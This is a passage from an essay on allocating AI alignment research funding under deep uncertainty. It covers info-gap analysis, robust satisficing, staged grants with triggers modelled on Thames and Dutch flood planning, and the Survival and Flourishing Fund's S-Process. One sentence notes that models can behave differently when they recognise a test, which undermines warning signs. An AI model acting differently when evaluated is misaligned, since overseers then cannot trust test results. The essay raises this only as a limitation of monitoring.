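The team then scored the options on five other criteria, including cost, carbon emissions and public acceptance. Combinations of rainwater collection, water reuse, efficiency measures and transfers from elsewhere in the region now ranked above a bigger reservoir. This result depends partly on the team's judgment, since the researchers assigned the public acceptance scores themselves and gave reservoir expansion the worst one.

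Following a single path outward from the estimate takes far fewer simulation runs, but it could miss a bad combination of unknowns off that path. To check, the team simulated random combinations for one of the plans. All the results fell between the path where everything went wrong and the path where everything went right.

This works for a reservoir because less rain and more demand are bad for every plan. An alignment funder often doesn't know which direction is harmful. Earlier arrival of powerful AI would hurt slow theoretical work, but it could help research that needs capable models to study. The funder would therefore have to search the whole of each range, not just one path.

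### Searching near a poor estimate

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has argued since 2006 that info-gap analysis is unsuitable for the severe uncertainty it is supposed to handle. His *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich 2022) repeats the argument in response to a textbook chapter by Ben-Haim. Under deep uncertainty, the best estimate may be little more than a guess, and a planner has no reason to think the truth lies near it. Yet info-gap analysis searches outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure. Sniedovich calls the unexplored area beyond that point the method's "No-man's Land".

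Suppose the funder in the invented example estimates *u* at 0.7 instead of 0.2. Training methods then raise the risk by 1 even if the estimate is exactly right, so their robustness drops from 0.4 to zero. Tests, whose estimate hasn't changed, still have a robustness of 0.3 and now rank above training methods. The ranking depends on the estimate of *u*, so it is a guess if 0.2 and 0.7 are both guesses.

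A portfolio can also look fragile near the estimate but be safe almost everywhere else. For example, another project might do harm only when *u* is between 0.25 and 0.3. With an estimate of 0.2, its robustness would be 0.05, even though it would be harmless in 95 percent of the range. Training methods have eight times the robustness but do harm in 40 percent of the range.

Ben-Haim replies that starting from a model doesn't confine the analysis to the area around it. The planner can be confident over a wide range around the estimate if the robustness is large, but only close to the estimate if it is small. In the example, an error of 0.8 covers every possible value of *u*, so the finding that the mix never raises the risk is not local.

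The reply is weaker for training methods. Ben-Haim accepts that the analyst must judge whether a given robustness is large. To judge whether a robustness of 0.4 is large, the funder needs some idea of how far the true value could be from 0.2, but the method was supposed to work without knowing that range.

Water planners have another reason to start from a central estimate. Korteling and colleagues cite climate change studies in which experts broadly agreed on the central values but disagreed widely about the ranges. Alignment researchers can't count on agreement even about the central value. In the dispute over RLHF, the two sides' guesses about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI did not overlap, so a midpoint would represent neither view well.

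The funder could repeat the analysis from each person's estimate. An estimate of 0.2 can be too low by 0.4 before training methods do harm, and an estimate of 0.5 can be too low by 0.1. In both cases the harm starts when *u* passes 0.6, so the funder could report that figure and leave out the estimate. With a single unknown, info-gap analysis therefore adds little to a break-even calculation. It is more useful with many unknowns, because the edge of the harmful region is then hard to describe and a single distance to it is easier to understand. But that distance depends on the estimate and the scale as well as on the project.

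### Whether the method is a worst-case rule

Sniedovich's other main claim is that info-gap robustness isn't new. Mathematicians and engineers have used the same measure since the 1960s, under the name "radius of stability", to describe how far they can disturb a system before it breaks down. They normally use it for small disturbances around a value they have good reason to trust.

Sniedovich also gives a short, correct proof that the method is a special case of Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case. In the maximin version, the planner chooses a portfolio and a value of *h*, trying to make *h* as large as possible. An imaginary opponent then picks the worst future in *U*(*h*), and the planner's choice is allowed only if the portfolio still meets the requirement in that future.

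Ben-Haim answers that worst-case analysis and info-gap analysis suit planners with different information. A planner who knows a meaningful limit on what could happen can use worst-case analysis to calculate how bad things could get. Without knowing that limit, a planner can still use info-gap analysis to calculate how wrong the models can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

Sniedovich is right that info-gap and worst-case analysis use the same mathematics, but they require different inputs from the planner. Both use the same lines in the example. A worst-case planner fixes the error and compares the worst results, and so chooses training methods at an error of 0.2 and theory at 0.4. An info-gap planner fixes the requirement and compares how large the error can be before each option fails to meet it. A funder may find it easier to state what result would be unacceptable than to say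 how wrong an estimate of spillover could be.

### Whether robust choices are more likely to succeed

Ben-Haim argues that the more robust option is often also the more likely to succeed. This is easiest to see when one option's outcome is certain, as theory's is in the example. If the requirement is 1 or less, theory is sure to meet it, so no other option can be more likely to succeed. If the requirement is higher, theory is sure to miss it, so every other option is at least as likely to succeed. The funder can therefore make the better choice between theory and another option without knowing any probabilities.

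Ben-Haim extends the argument to choices between two uncertain options, but claims only that it holds in many situations. It can fail when comparing training methods with tests. Suppose *u* has a 30 percent chance of being above 0.6, and *w* has a 10 percent chance of being above 0.5. Tests are then much less likely to do harm, even though training methods have higher robustness. Sniedovich objects that a theory without probabilities can't rank options by their chance of success, and quotes Ben-Haim's 1994 warning that "we have no rigorous basis for evaluating how likely failure may be".

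As further support, Ben-Haim cites evidence that foraging animals and investors often follow robust strategies in settings where competition eliminates those who bet badly. This evidence doesn't carry over well to research funding, because an animal makes the same kind of choice many times and soon goes hungry if it chooses badly, whereas an alignment funder makes a few large bets and may never learn which ones did harm.

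### What independent reviewers concluded

*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) examined how ecologists had used info-gap analysis. The paper raised four concerns: the results are sensitive to the first estimate, the method searches only locally around that estimate, the scale of the errors is arbitrary, and users relied on unstated ideas about which futures were plausible. It advised ecologists not to adopt the method by default whenever uncertainty is severe, and to explain why it should give useful answers in their particular case.

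A 2009 report for the British government by Bramley and colleagues reached a similar view about flood planning. They thought it paradoxical to assume that the most likely future is known when the problem is that nobody knows it. Sniedovich quotes both assessments at length and chose the critical passages, but the criticisms are specific and the invented example supports several of them.

Some users claim less for info-gap analysis. Hine and Hall, who applied it to flood risk in 2010, describe it as something like an extended and structured sensitivity analysis. A funder could use info-gap curves this way to see which portfolios depend most on a disputed estimate, without claiming any protection if the true value is far from that estimate. Some studies compare the method with its rivals on the same planning problem, and these are a better test of its practical value than the argument over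 its name.

### Whether "robust and good enough" is a sound rule

A planner who rejects Ben-Haim's formula may still accept the idea behind it, that a choice made under deep uncertainty should be good enough across a wide range of possibilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines the version of this idea that RAND's analysts use in Robust Decision Making.

One argument for info-gap analysis is that the option with the best average result under a best guess at the probabilities might be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Some rules that consider a whole set of probability assignments have a related fault, because they depend too heavily on one or two members of the set. One such rule allows any option that comes out best under at least one assignment. Another judges each option only by the assignment under which it does worst. Intuitively,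 a planner should care how many of the assignments favor an option.

Counting each plausible estimate equally brings back the kind of single probability that the funder had said nobody could supply. Suppose three estimates of the chance of large spillover, 10, 40 and 70 percent, are all consistent with the evidence. A funder who gives each an equal vote is coming very close to giving each a one-third chance of being right, and the average is then 40 percent.

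Mogensen and Thorstad suggest avoiding this problem by denying that any of the three estimates is the true one. If the evidence is vague, the right state of mind may be equally vague, and the whole set of estimates represents it. Counting the estimates then isn't the same as giving each a probability of being right. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because planners often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct answer exists.

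The reply also doesn't work when a planner counts futures instead of assigning them probabilities, as Robust Decision Making usually does, since exactly one future will come true. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to deny in this case that counting futures equally implicitly treats them as equally probable. Info-gap analysis avoids this problem because it measures the distance to the nearest failure instead of counting futures. Its drawback is that it depends on the starting estimate.

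They also ask why a planner should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the option that is best under the most probabilities. Simon's original reason was that searching takes effort, so people sensibly stop at the first acceptable option. That reason doesn't apply when all the options are already known.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in the theory of voting, treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Choosing the option that is best for the most voters resembles an ordinary election, which is vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. The combined policy wins, but if two versions with different subsidies are on the ballot, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for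 every option they find acceptable. Most supporters of one combined policy would also approve of the other, so adding a second version does not split the vote.

Vote-splitting matters for research funding because the list of options is partly arbitrary. An applicant can present a project as one proposal or as five variants, and the number of variants shouldn't affect whether that kind of work is funded.

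The protection holds only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed level. RAND's analysts often define it as low regret, which depends on the other options. Adding an option can therefore make a winning option lose, as adding the reckless project did in the regret table. Defenders of regret say it helps decision-makers avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding the distortions that added options cause.

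They add that a fixed level suits catastrophes better than regret does. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, that would be a catastrophe even if people then discovered that nothing could have prevented it, but measuring by regret would not count it as a failure.

A poor option can still meet a fixed requirement. In the invented example, leaving the money unspent never raises the risk, so it meets the requirement as reliably as theory does, although theory is better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as necessary but not sufficient for choosing an option. The planner can then discard any option that another one beats in every future, and choose among the rest on other grounds.

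They reach no firm verdict on the rule. Approval voting may be better than an ordinary election but worse than other voting methods, some of which need no level of acceptability. Nobody can settle the matter from experience yet, because the plans are supposed to work over many decades and their outcomes aren't known.

In alignment funding, it is also hard to choose the required level. There is an obvious reason to require that a portfolio not raise the risk, but no obvious reason to require that it lower the risk by at least 1. A reduction of 0.9 is nearly as valuable as a reduction of 1, and a reduction of 4 is much more valuable than either. This is a reason to set the requirement at zero and use another rule to choose among the portfolios that meet it, as with the limit on harm in the regret analysis.

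## Funding in stages, with warning signs agreed in advance

Scenario discovery, regret analysis and info-gap analysis mostly treat a portfolio as a single choice. But a funder pays for research over several years and can learn from the early results. In adaptive planning, the funder makes only the decisions that can't wait, keeps other options open, and agrees in advance what evidence would change the plan.

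### Signposts, triggers and pathways

Suppose a town on a rising river repairs its flood wall now, measures the river every year, and agrees to start planning a higher wall once the average winter level has risen by 30 centimeters. The river level is a signpost, something the town has chosen in advance to watch for signs that it should change course. The 30-centimeter rise is the trigger, the point at which the town has agreed to act.

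Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe a plan as a series of actions, each of which works only up to a point. The town's wall reaches its "adaptation tipping point" when it no longer gives the protection the town requires. The town could then raise the wall, widen the river or move houses. Each possible sequence of actions is an adaptation pathway, and planners draw the pathways as a branching map. They work backward from the tipping point to find the last date for a decision:

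latest decision = expected tipping point − lead time

Lead time is the time needed to study, prepare and carry out the next action. If the wall will become inadequate in 2060 and a higher one takes 15 years to plan and build, the town has to decide by 2045. The warning has to come earlier still, because people need time to notice it and agree on what it means.

Some signposts track the cause of a problem, such as sea level, and others track the damage, such as the cost of floods. Causes usually give an earlier and clearer warning because fewer other things affect them. Damage may convince officials more easily because it concerns what they are responsible for. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest using both kinds.

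A plan that relies on changing course works only if the planner can do so in time. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends testing that ability before adopting the plan, because acting too early wastes money and acting too late allows avoidable damage.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from storm tides since the early 1980s. Together with 330 kilometers of walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, published a plan for the estuary to 2100. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the first ten years of monitoring, describes the plan as the first British strategy for tidal floods to make recommendations for a range of climate futures.

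The plan sets the heights to which each stretch of wall must rise, but the dates can move. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings the work forward. It has also put off the most expensive choice, what to do about the barrier itself. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options:

- upgrade the existing barrier
- upgrade it and let four areas of marsh store flood water
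- build a new barrier with one set of gates at Gravesend Reach
- build the same kind of barrier at Long Reach
- build a barrier with two sets of gates, and locks for ships, at Gravesend Reach
- build that larger barrier at Long Reach
- add a second set of gates and locks to the existing barrier.

The first four options have very similar costs and benefits. The agency can't justify a second set of gates on current projections, but it expects London to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses now.

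Keeping options open isn't free, because the agency needs rights to land for all the options until it chooses, and demand for land in the area is very high.

Every five years the agency checks ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defenses, the operation of the barrier, the number of people and properties, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. Every ten years it reviews the whole plan.

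The clearest trigger is how often the barrier closes. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. When closures approach that limit, raising the walls upstream can let more high tides pass safely through the open barrier.

### What the ten-year review changed

By 2021 the indicators gave mixed evidence. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen about 1.4 millimeters a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 millimeters a year since 1990. Over 30 years, 93 percent of the river flows studied had increased, but the Environment Agency could not tell whether this was a lasting change or chance.

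Closures showed no statistically significant increase. Only three years had more than ten closures (24 in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14). The 2013–14 figure equals the limit, but the limit applies to the average, so that year alone did not set off the trigger.

The agency nevertheless made the deadline for raising the upstream walls 15 years earlier because of a forecast. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a model that simulates many possible futures, varying sea level, tides, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts. With newer climate projections and peaks in the multi-year tidal cycle included, closures would reach the limit much sooner than the original plan had assumed.

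| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream defenses | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the upstream defenses | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defenses again | 2100 | 2090 |

According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency moved the choice of option to an earlier date to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also reopened lower-ranked options. The 2012 plan favored upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but a new economic review found much smaller differences between the options. Committing early to either favorite would have ruled out options that now look about as good.

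The new dates may already be too late. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report, wrote that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. A decision in 2040 would then leave just enough time to meet the 2070 deadline, but a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 would require a decision between 2020 and 2030. Thirty years is the longest estimate, and upgrading the existing barrier might be quicker, but a changed forecast can still make a planned decision date too late.

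### Separating a signal from noise in the Netherlands

The Dutch Delta Programme prepares the country for floods and shortages of fresh water. Its short-term work includes strengthening dikes and widening rivers, and it has mapped out larger steps for later. PBL (2016), the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advised setting up a group to watch for outside changes that could affect the plan. The programme now has a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy.

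Weather varies so much from year to year that it can hide a trend from the group. Suppose a river's yearly peak rises by 1 centimeter a year on average but typically varies by 10 centimeters around that trend. A standard statistical test would usually need about 17 years of measurements to distinguish the rise from chance. If the variation were only 5 centimeters, about 11 years would be enough, so reducing the noise would let the group detect the same trend sooner.

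Haasnoot and colleagues report several ways of doing this. They track the global average sea level as well as the level along the Dutch coast, because the global figure should show a change earlier. They look at average river flow in the summer half of the year, which gives an earlier signal than rare extremes, and combine records of extreme flows from ten rivers in northwestern Europe. They count alarms at the storm barriers as well as closures, since alarms happen more often.

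Each of these measures is less direct than the one it supplements. A rise in global sea level doesn't prove that a particular Dutch dike will fail, so planners have to decide what a weak signal justifies. When the group warned of possible faster sea-level rise, the Delta Programme paid for more research and kept its timetable. That was a cheap response to a weak signal, but enough only if the research finished before a decision had to be made.

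Some people in the programme doubted that they needed the group, because they already used scenarios and updated their plans every six years. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017), which also studied the Delta Programme, found that planners need to separate technical signposts from political ones and involve different people in each. In alignment, a model's score on a test would be a technical signpost, and a company's willingness to hold back a model that failed would be a political one.

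### Staging an alignment grant

A funder could apply the same method by paying for a small pilot and releasing the rest only if the pilot goes well. In the invented example, theory lowers the risk by 1 and training methods lower it by 6 − 10*u*, where *u* is the harm from faster capabilities. Suppose the funder spends a tenth of the budget on training methods and learns the true value of *u*. The other nine-tenths then go to training methods if *u* is below 0.5 and to theory otherwise.

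| Plan (invented example) | Result if *u* = 0 | Result if *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory only | 1 | 1 |
| Training methods only | 6 | −4 |
| 80% theory, 20% training methods | 2 | 0 |
| Pilot, then choose | 6 | 0.5 |

The staged plan never raises the risk, and it does at least as well as the 80/20 mix in every future. If theory and training methods are the only choices, the staged plan's largest regret is 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the best fixed mix, an even split.

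All this depends on the pilot giving the right answer. If *u* is 1 but the pilot makes it look low, the funder puts everything into training methods and raises the risk by 4. If the pilot makes this mistake in more than one in nine of the cases where *u* is 1, the staged plan raises the risk on average in those cases.

A funder could write similar triggers into real grants. The examples below are suggestions, and the right levels would depend on the project.

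| Project | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method | It raises the same model's general ability scores by more than an agreed amount | Delay publication and ask outside engineers how useful it would be to other companies |
| A safety test | It passes more planted faults than companies would let through without it | Stop developers from citing it in release decisions until the team fixes it |
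| AI agents that do research | The same agents do well when given a capability task | Restrict access to the code and pay for no larger version |
| A theory project | No other group has found a use for its results after two years | Review the approach and consider moving the money |

The grant agreement could also limit how much computing power a team uses, or how capable a model it trains, until an outside reviewer has checked the pilot. This keeps the experiment small while it is unclear whether the work reduces or increases risk.

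Review before publication matters most for spillover, which usually can't be prevented afterward. Reviewers could approve full release, release the finding without the code, share the finding only with safety teams, or delay release. A time limit would stop a slow review from becoming an unofficial veto. Reviewers would still need to give outsiders enough information to check important safety claims.

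Someone other than the project team should track the warning signs, since the team loses funding if one appears. The Dutch Signal Group is one model. A funder could appoint a few researchers who disagree about the project and pay them to do this for the length of the grant.

### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's alignment research organization, is an example of staged funding. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base, and the remaining $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

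These conditions protect the funder from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but neither measures whether the research reduces risk. Resolution's announcement mentions no condition about safety results, spillover or review before publication, although the grant agreement could include unpublished ones. Under the announced terms, a project that hired well and needed more computers could qualify for more money even if its results mainly helped companies build stronger models.

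Spillover is a reasonable concern here because Resolution plans to automate part of alignment theory, and others may be able to reuse tools that automate research. Resolution says it will not do large training runs, which limits one way of advancing capabilities. But the announcement presents this as part of the research plan, not as a condition of the funding.

Resolution's stated aim is either to speed up progress toward alignment that people can trust with more confidence, or to find evidence showing why alignment is hard. This makes honest reporting easier, because a team that counts bad news as a result has less reason to hide it when the next payment is due.

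There are good reasons for the large base. Researchers may not leave secure jobs for an organization that could lose its funding in six months. Resolution also argues that developers are building dangerous systems quickly and with more resources, so a slow start has its own downside. Coefficient Giving says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant, which left very little time to agree on technical triggers, but the two sides could still add some before the second payment is due.

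Other AI safety funders also fund in stages. Manifund reports that Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's program for new organizations, offers $200,000 to $2 million at first, then up to $20 million, and then up to $200 million or more. When the funding platform Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, Jaan Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million if other funders matched it. Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million for the first round and $10 million over the first year if it went well. Such conditions mostly test whether an organization can grow or attract support, which a harmful project might do very well.

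### When the warning comes too late

At the recent rate, sea level at Southend rises 18 millimeters between the Environment Agency's five-year reviews. Five years is longer than the one to four years that some AI company leaders have predicted it will take AI to match people at most work. Even a much faster review process could respond too late. If a team reports every three months, the funder takes a month to decide, and staff get three months' notice, up to seven months can pass between the first sign of trouble and the end of the work.

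Ending funding also does not undo the research. In October 2026, according to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher after objecting to the researcher's public statements. It could cancel the remaining money, but it had already paid out an earlier, faster grant. Research results are even harder to take back, because anyone can copy a published method and researchers who leave a canceled project keep what they learned.

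Paying in stages helps little when the main danger is a single idea, as the invented example can show. Suppose *u* is 1 and half the harm that training methods could do arrives with the first published result. The pilot then brings a benefit of 0.6 and a harm of 5. Even if the funder stops at once and spends the rest of the money on theory, the risk rises by 3.5, nearly as much as the 4 from funding training methods in full.

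Signposts may also be less trustworthy for AI than for tides, because models can behave differently when they recognize a test. It can also be unclear whether a trigger has been met, as with the early-warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed. People can then spend the time the warning was supposed to provide arguing about whether the trigger was met.

### Earlier checks and automatic triggers

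One reply is to make the first stage private as well as small. If the pilot in the invented example publishes nothing, it does almost no good or harm by itself. If the funder then finds that *u* is 1, it can spend the other nine-tenths on theory and lower the risk by 0.9, only 0.1 less than if it had funded theory from the start. If *u* is 0, the team can publish and continue, and the funder still gets the full benefit of 6 as long as the delay doesn't reduce it.

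A private pilot can show whether a method makes a model more capable, but not how many companies will use it or whether they would soon have found it themselves. Outside engineers could make an informed guess, but asking them means telling more people about the idea. Keeping a pilot secret is harder for university researchers, whose careers depend on publishing.

Funders can also watch for earlier signs, such as a jump in ability scores during the pilot or a request for the code from a company's engineers. By the time a rival company announces a product based on a grantee's method, the harm has probably happened. The earlier signs will sometimes be wrong, so they are better reasons for a quick check than for ending the grant.

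As in the Thames plan, a funder could also tie reviews to levels instead of dates, requiring a new review whenever the models in a project reach an agreed level of ability. If progress sped up, the reviews would come sooner. The funder would still need reviewers who were ready to start, just as the Environment Agency needs land before it knows where it will build. The funder could put reviewers on contract when the grant begins and approve a replacement project in advance, so that stopping one line of work doesn't leave the money idle.

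Triggers can also be automatic. A grant normally continues unless someone decides to stop it, but the agreement could pause the next payment until an independent reviewer confirms that the project has stayed within its limits. This saves time and makes it harder for a funder who likes the team to explain away a bad result.

This also produces more false alarms. In the invented example with the published pilot, mistakenly stopping training methods when *u* is 0 reduces the benefit from 6 to 1.5. Mistakenly continuing when *u* is 1 turns a benefit of 0.5 into a harm of 4. Either mistake makes the outcome worse by 4.5, so a funder who thought the two values of *u* equally likely, and weighed gains and losses equally, would set the trigger to minimize the total number of mistakes. A funder who cared more about avoiding harm would set it lower and accept more false alarms.

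A short automatic pause is less disruptive than canceling the grant, so the funder can reserve cancellation for stronger evidence. Pauses work better for experiments that a team can resume a few weeks later than for long theoretical work, where repeated interruptions could drive researchers away. Ideas can leak even when a team keeps its results private. If a leak of the first result could do most of the damage, staging the payments doesn't help much, and the funder has to decide whether to support the project before paying anything.

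## Combining evaluators who disagree about whether a project helps

A funder's advisers may disagree about whether a project helps at all. The funder could average their views, let each adviser direct part of the money, or let any one of them block a grant. These rules can produce very different portfolios from the same opinions.

### How the S-Process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a procedure called the S-Process, where the "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn, Oliver Habryka and two colleagues developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, and a company called Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes how the simulation works. A round goes roughly like this:

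1. The funders choose four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders, to read the applications.
2. For each application they assess, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.
3. An algorithm goes around the recommenders in turn. At each turn it assigns some money to whichever project that recommender's curves value most at that point.
4. The recommenders look at the resulting table of grants, vote on what to discuss, argue, and revise their curves. The algorithm then runs again.
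5. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value letting each one direct another dollar.
6. The recommenders' curves become final at the end of the last meeting. The funders can still adjust the amounts, and they decide whether to pay.

To illustrate how the curves work, suppose a recommender has $1 million to direct. The first dollar to project A is worth 10 units of good, and the value of further dollars falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The first dollar to project B is worth 6 units, and the value falls steadily to zero at $3 million. The algorithm gives A the first $400,000, at which point the next dollar to A is also worth 6. It then divides the rest so that the next dollar stays equally valuable in both, and each project ends up with $500,000. If the recommender had carelessly set B's value to reach zero at $1.5 million, B would have received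 about $429,000.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the 2026 recommenders, describes such a mistake. A colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed some of the curves after the author objected. Another recommender, who thought the post might be about them, replied that the figure had made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall.

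The funders' curves can matter even more than the recommenders'. For the 2026 round, the fund planned for the three recommenders in its Freedom Track, one of three panels, to direct $2 million to $4 million. They directed $31.22 million, almost half of the round, according to Manifund.

### Why one strong supporter can be enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the system generally favors projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone is excited about. This follows from the turn-taking, because a recommender who dislikes a project can decline to fund it but can't reduce what others give it.

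In the invented example of theory, training methods and tests, suppose three evaluators each direct a third of the budget. One puts *u*, the harm from faster capabilities, at 0.2, and so expects that spending the full budget on training methods would lower the risk by 4. The other two put *u* at 0.9 and expect it to raise the risk by 3. A funder who averaged these forecasts would expect a rise of about 0.7 and would not fund training methods. When the evaluators choose separately, the first spends their third on training methods and the other two spend theirs on theory. If the first evaluator is right about *u*, this portfolio lowers the risk by 2. If the other two are right, it raises the risk by about 0.3, whereas spending the full budget on theory would have lowered it by 1.

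There is a good case for letting one supporter's approval be enough to fund a project. Committees that need broad agreement tend to pick projects that nobody objects to, and an unusual idea may look wrong to most experts until it works. *SFF is very suboptimal* criticizes SFF but calls its basic idea attractive because several different perspectives each get their best projects funded. But when it is unclear whether a project would help or harm overall, a supporter who is wrong can cause damage that the critics foresaw.

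SFF partly corrects for this in two ways. The first is a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of all the recommenders' curves. It accounted for about a tenth of the money recommended in 2025 and a sixth in 2026. The second is public dissent. The fund puts an asterisk beside a grant if one recommender wants to disown it, and two asterisks if at least two do. Only two of the 88 grants in 2025 were marked, $30,000 to Zig Zag Technology and $667,000 to Ovelle Bio, and both remained recommended.

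Strong support from a few people doesn't prove that the others objected. In 2025 the Freedom Track accounted for $1.002 million of the $1.014 million recommended for PIBBSS, an organization that supports alignment research. The six Main Track recommenders gave $12,000, and the simulated average added nothing. The others may have doubted its work, or they may have liked it but spent their money elsewhere once they saw it was fully funded.

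### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when several well-meaning people each estimate whether an action that affects everyone would do good, and any one of them can take it alone. The most optimistic person then decides, so the group acts too often, even if its members' estimates are right on average.

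If each of *n* funders has a chance *p* of misjudging a harmful project as good, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them funds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five funders each have a 20 percent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With thirteen funders, the number that Manifund profiles, it rises to about 95 percent. Adding careful funders therefore makes a harmful project more likely to get money, as long as each decides alone.

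Even much smaller error rates can lead to harmful grants when enough people can make them. SFF's Speculation Grants are quick grants made outside the main rounds, and Manifund reports that around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for them. If all 40 considered a harmful project and each had an independent 2 percent chance of misjudging it, the chance of at least one mistake would be 55 percent. A Speculation Grant also guarantees that the main round will consider the applicant.

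Lightcone Commons, the newer funding platform that Habryka announced, builds on the same technology. Its evaluators can recommend any organization on their own authority, including ones that never applied, and they receive 2 percent of the money that funders allocate to them. This rewards them for finding projects but not for persuading colleagues to reject a harmful one. Funders can see nearly all the evaluations before they commit money, so they can take criticism into account.

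These calculations assume that funders make mistakes independently. If they all read the same forum posts and share the same blind spots, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, five funders who always agree have a 20 percent chance of backing the harmful project, the same as one funder. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make a second opinion less useful. Funders do share some evaluators. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF recommenders in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

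Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that people in this position talk to one another, defer to the group, or at least consider why nobody else has acted. Others' inaction can be surprisingly strong evidence against a project. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each of five funders independently judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. One funder thinks it is good and the other four think it is harmful. A supporter who trusts the others' judgment as much as their own should put the chance that the proposal is good at about 1.5 percent.

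Evaluators who say nothing about a project don't necessarily oppose it. In the 2026 round, SFF asked recommenders to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50, so many zeros probably meant that nobody had looked closely. A supporter can learn much more from a colleague who has studied the proposal and says it would do harm.

### The advisory panel and the 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund set up its 2026 advisory panel on disputed grants to get this kind of opinion. According to its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), nine organizations took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

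The panel has no power to approve or reject grants and no formal role in the S-Process. SFC can decline to handle a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, and it uses the panel's opinions to help decide. SFC typically tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but shows each organization's answers only to SFC staff and the funders. This lets organizations criticize each other without starting a feud, but it also prevents applicants from challenging a particular critic's reasoning.

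The members know the field because they work in it, which also gives them a stake in who gets funded. In 2025 SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety. An organization could honestly overrate the danger of a rival's approach, or judge a partner too leniently. Having nine members dilutes any one member's bias, but not a bias against newcomers that all established organizations share.

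The panel's first year went badly. SFC's early messages told recommenders that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. SFC later called this a miscommunication caused by internal confusion, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. In a September 9 update quoted by Manifund, Ashkie wrote that the round's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also declined to handle some grants that the evaluators recommended.

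SFC may have refused grants for reasons other than the risk from research. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written before the decisions, also criticizes confusing eligibility rules meant to limit the share of money going to advocacy. An outsider would need to know which grants SFC refused, and why, to judge whether the refusals prevented harm.

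The dispute could have been smaller if everyone had known from the start who could stop a grant. According to the post, recommenders had spent far more than the 30 hours SFF had told them to expect, and SFC then overruled some of them. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more upheaval, because it would then expect more grants to carry serious risks.

### Finding the projects that every view supports

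Some projects may deserve money whichever adviser is right. A method for finding them comes from Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust portfolio decision analysis*. It compares whole portfolios instead of single projects. One portfolio dominates another if it does better under every plausible set of beliefs, where a set of beliefs means one expert's or one study's probabilities for what each portfolio would achieve. The planner discards every dominated portfolio and looks at which projects appear in the ones that remain:

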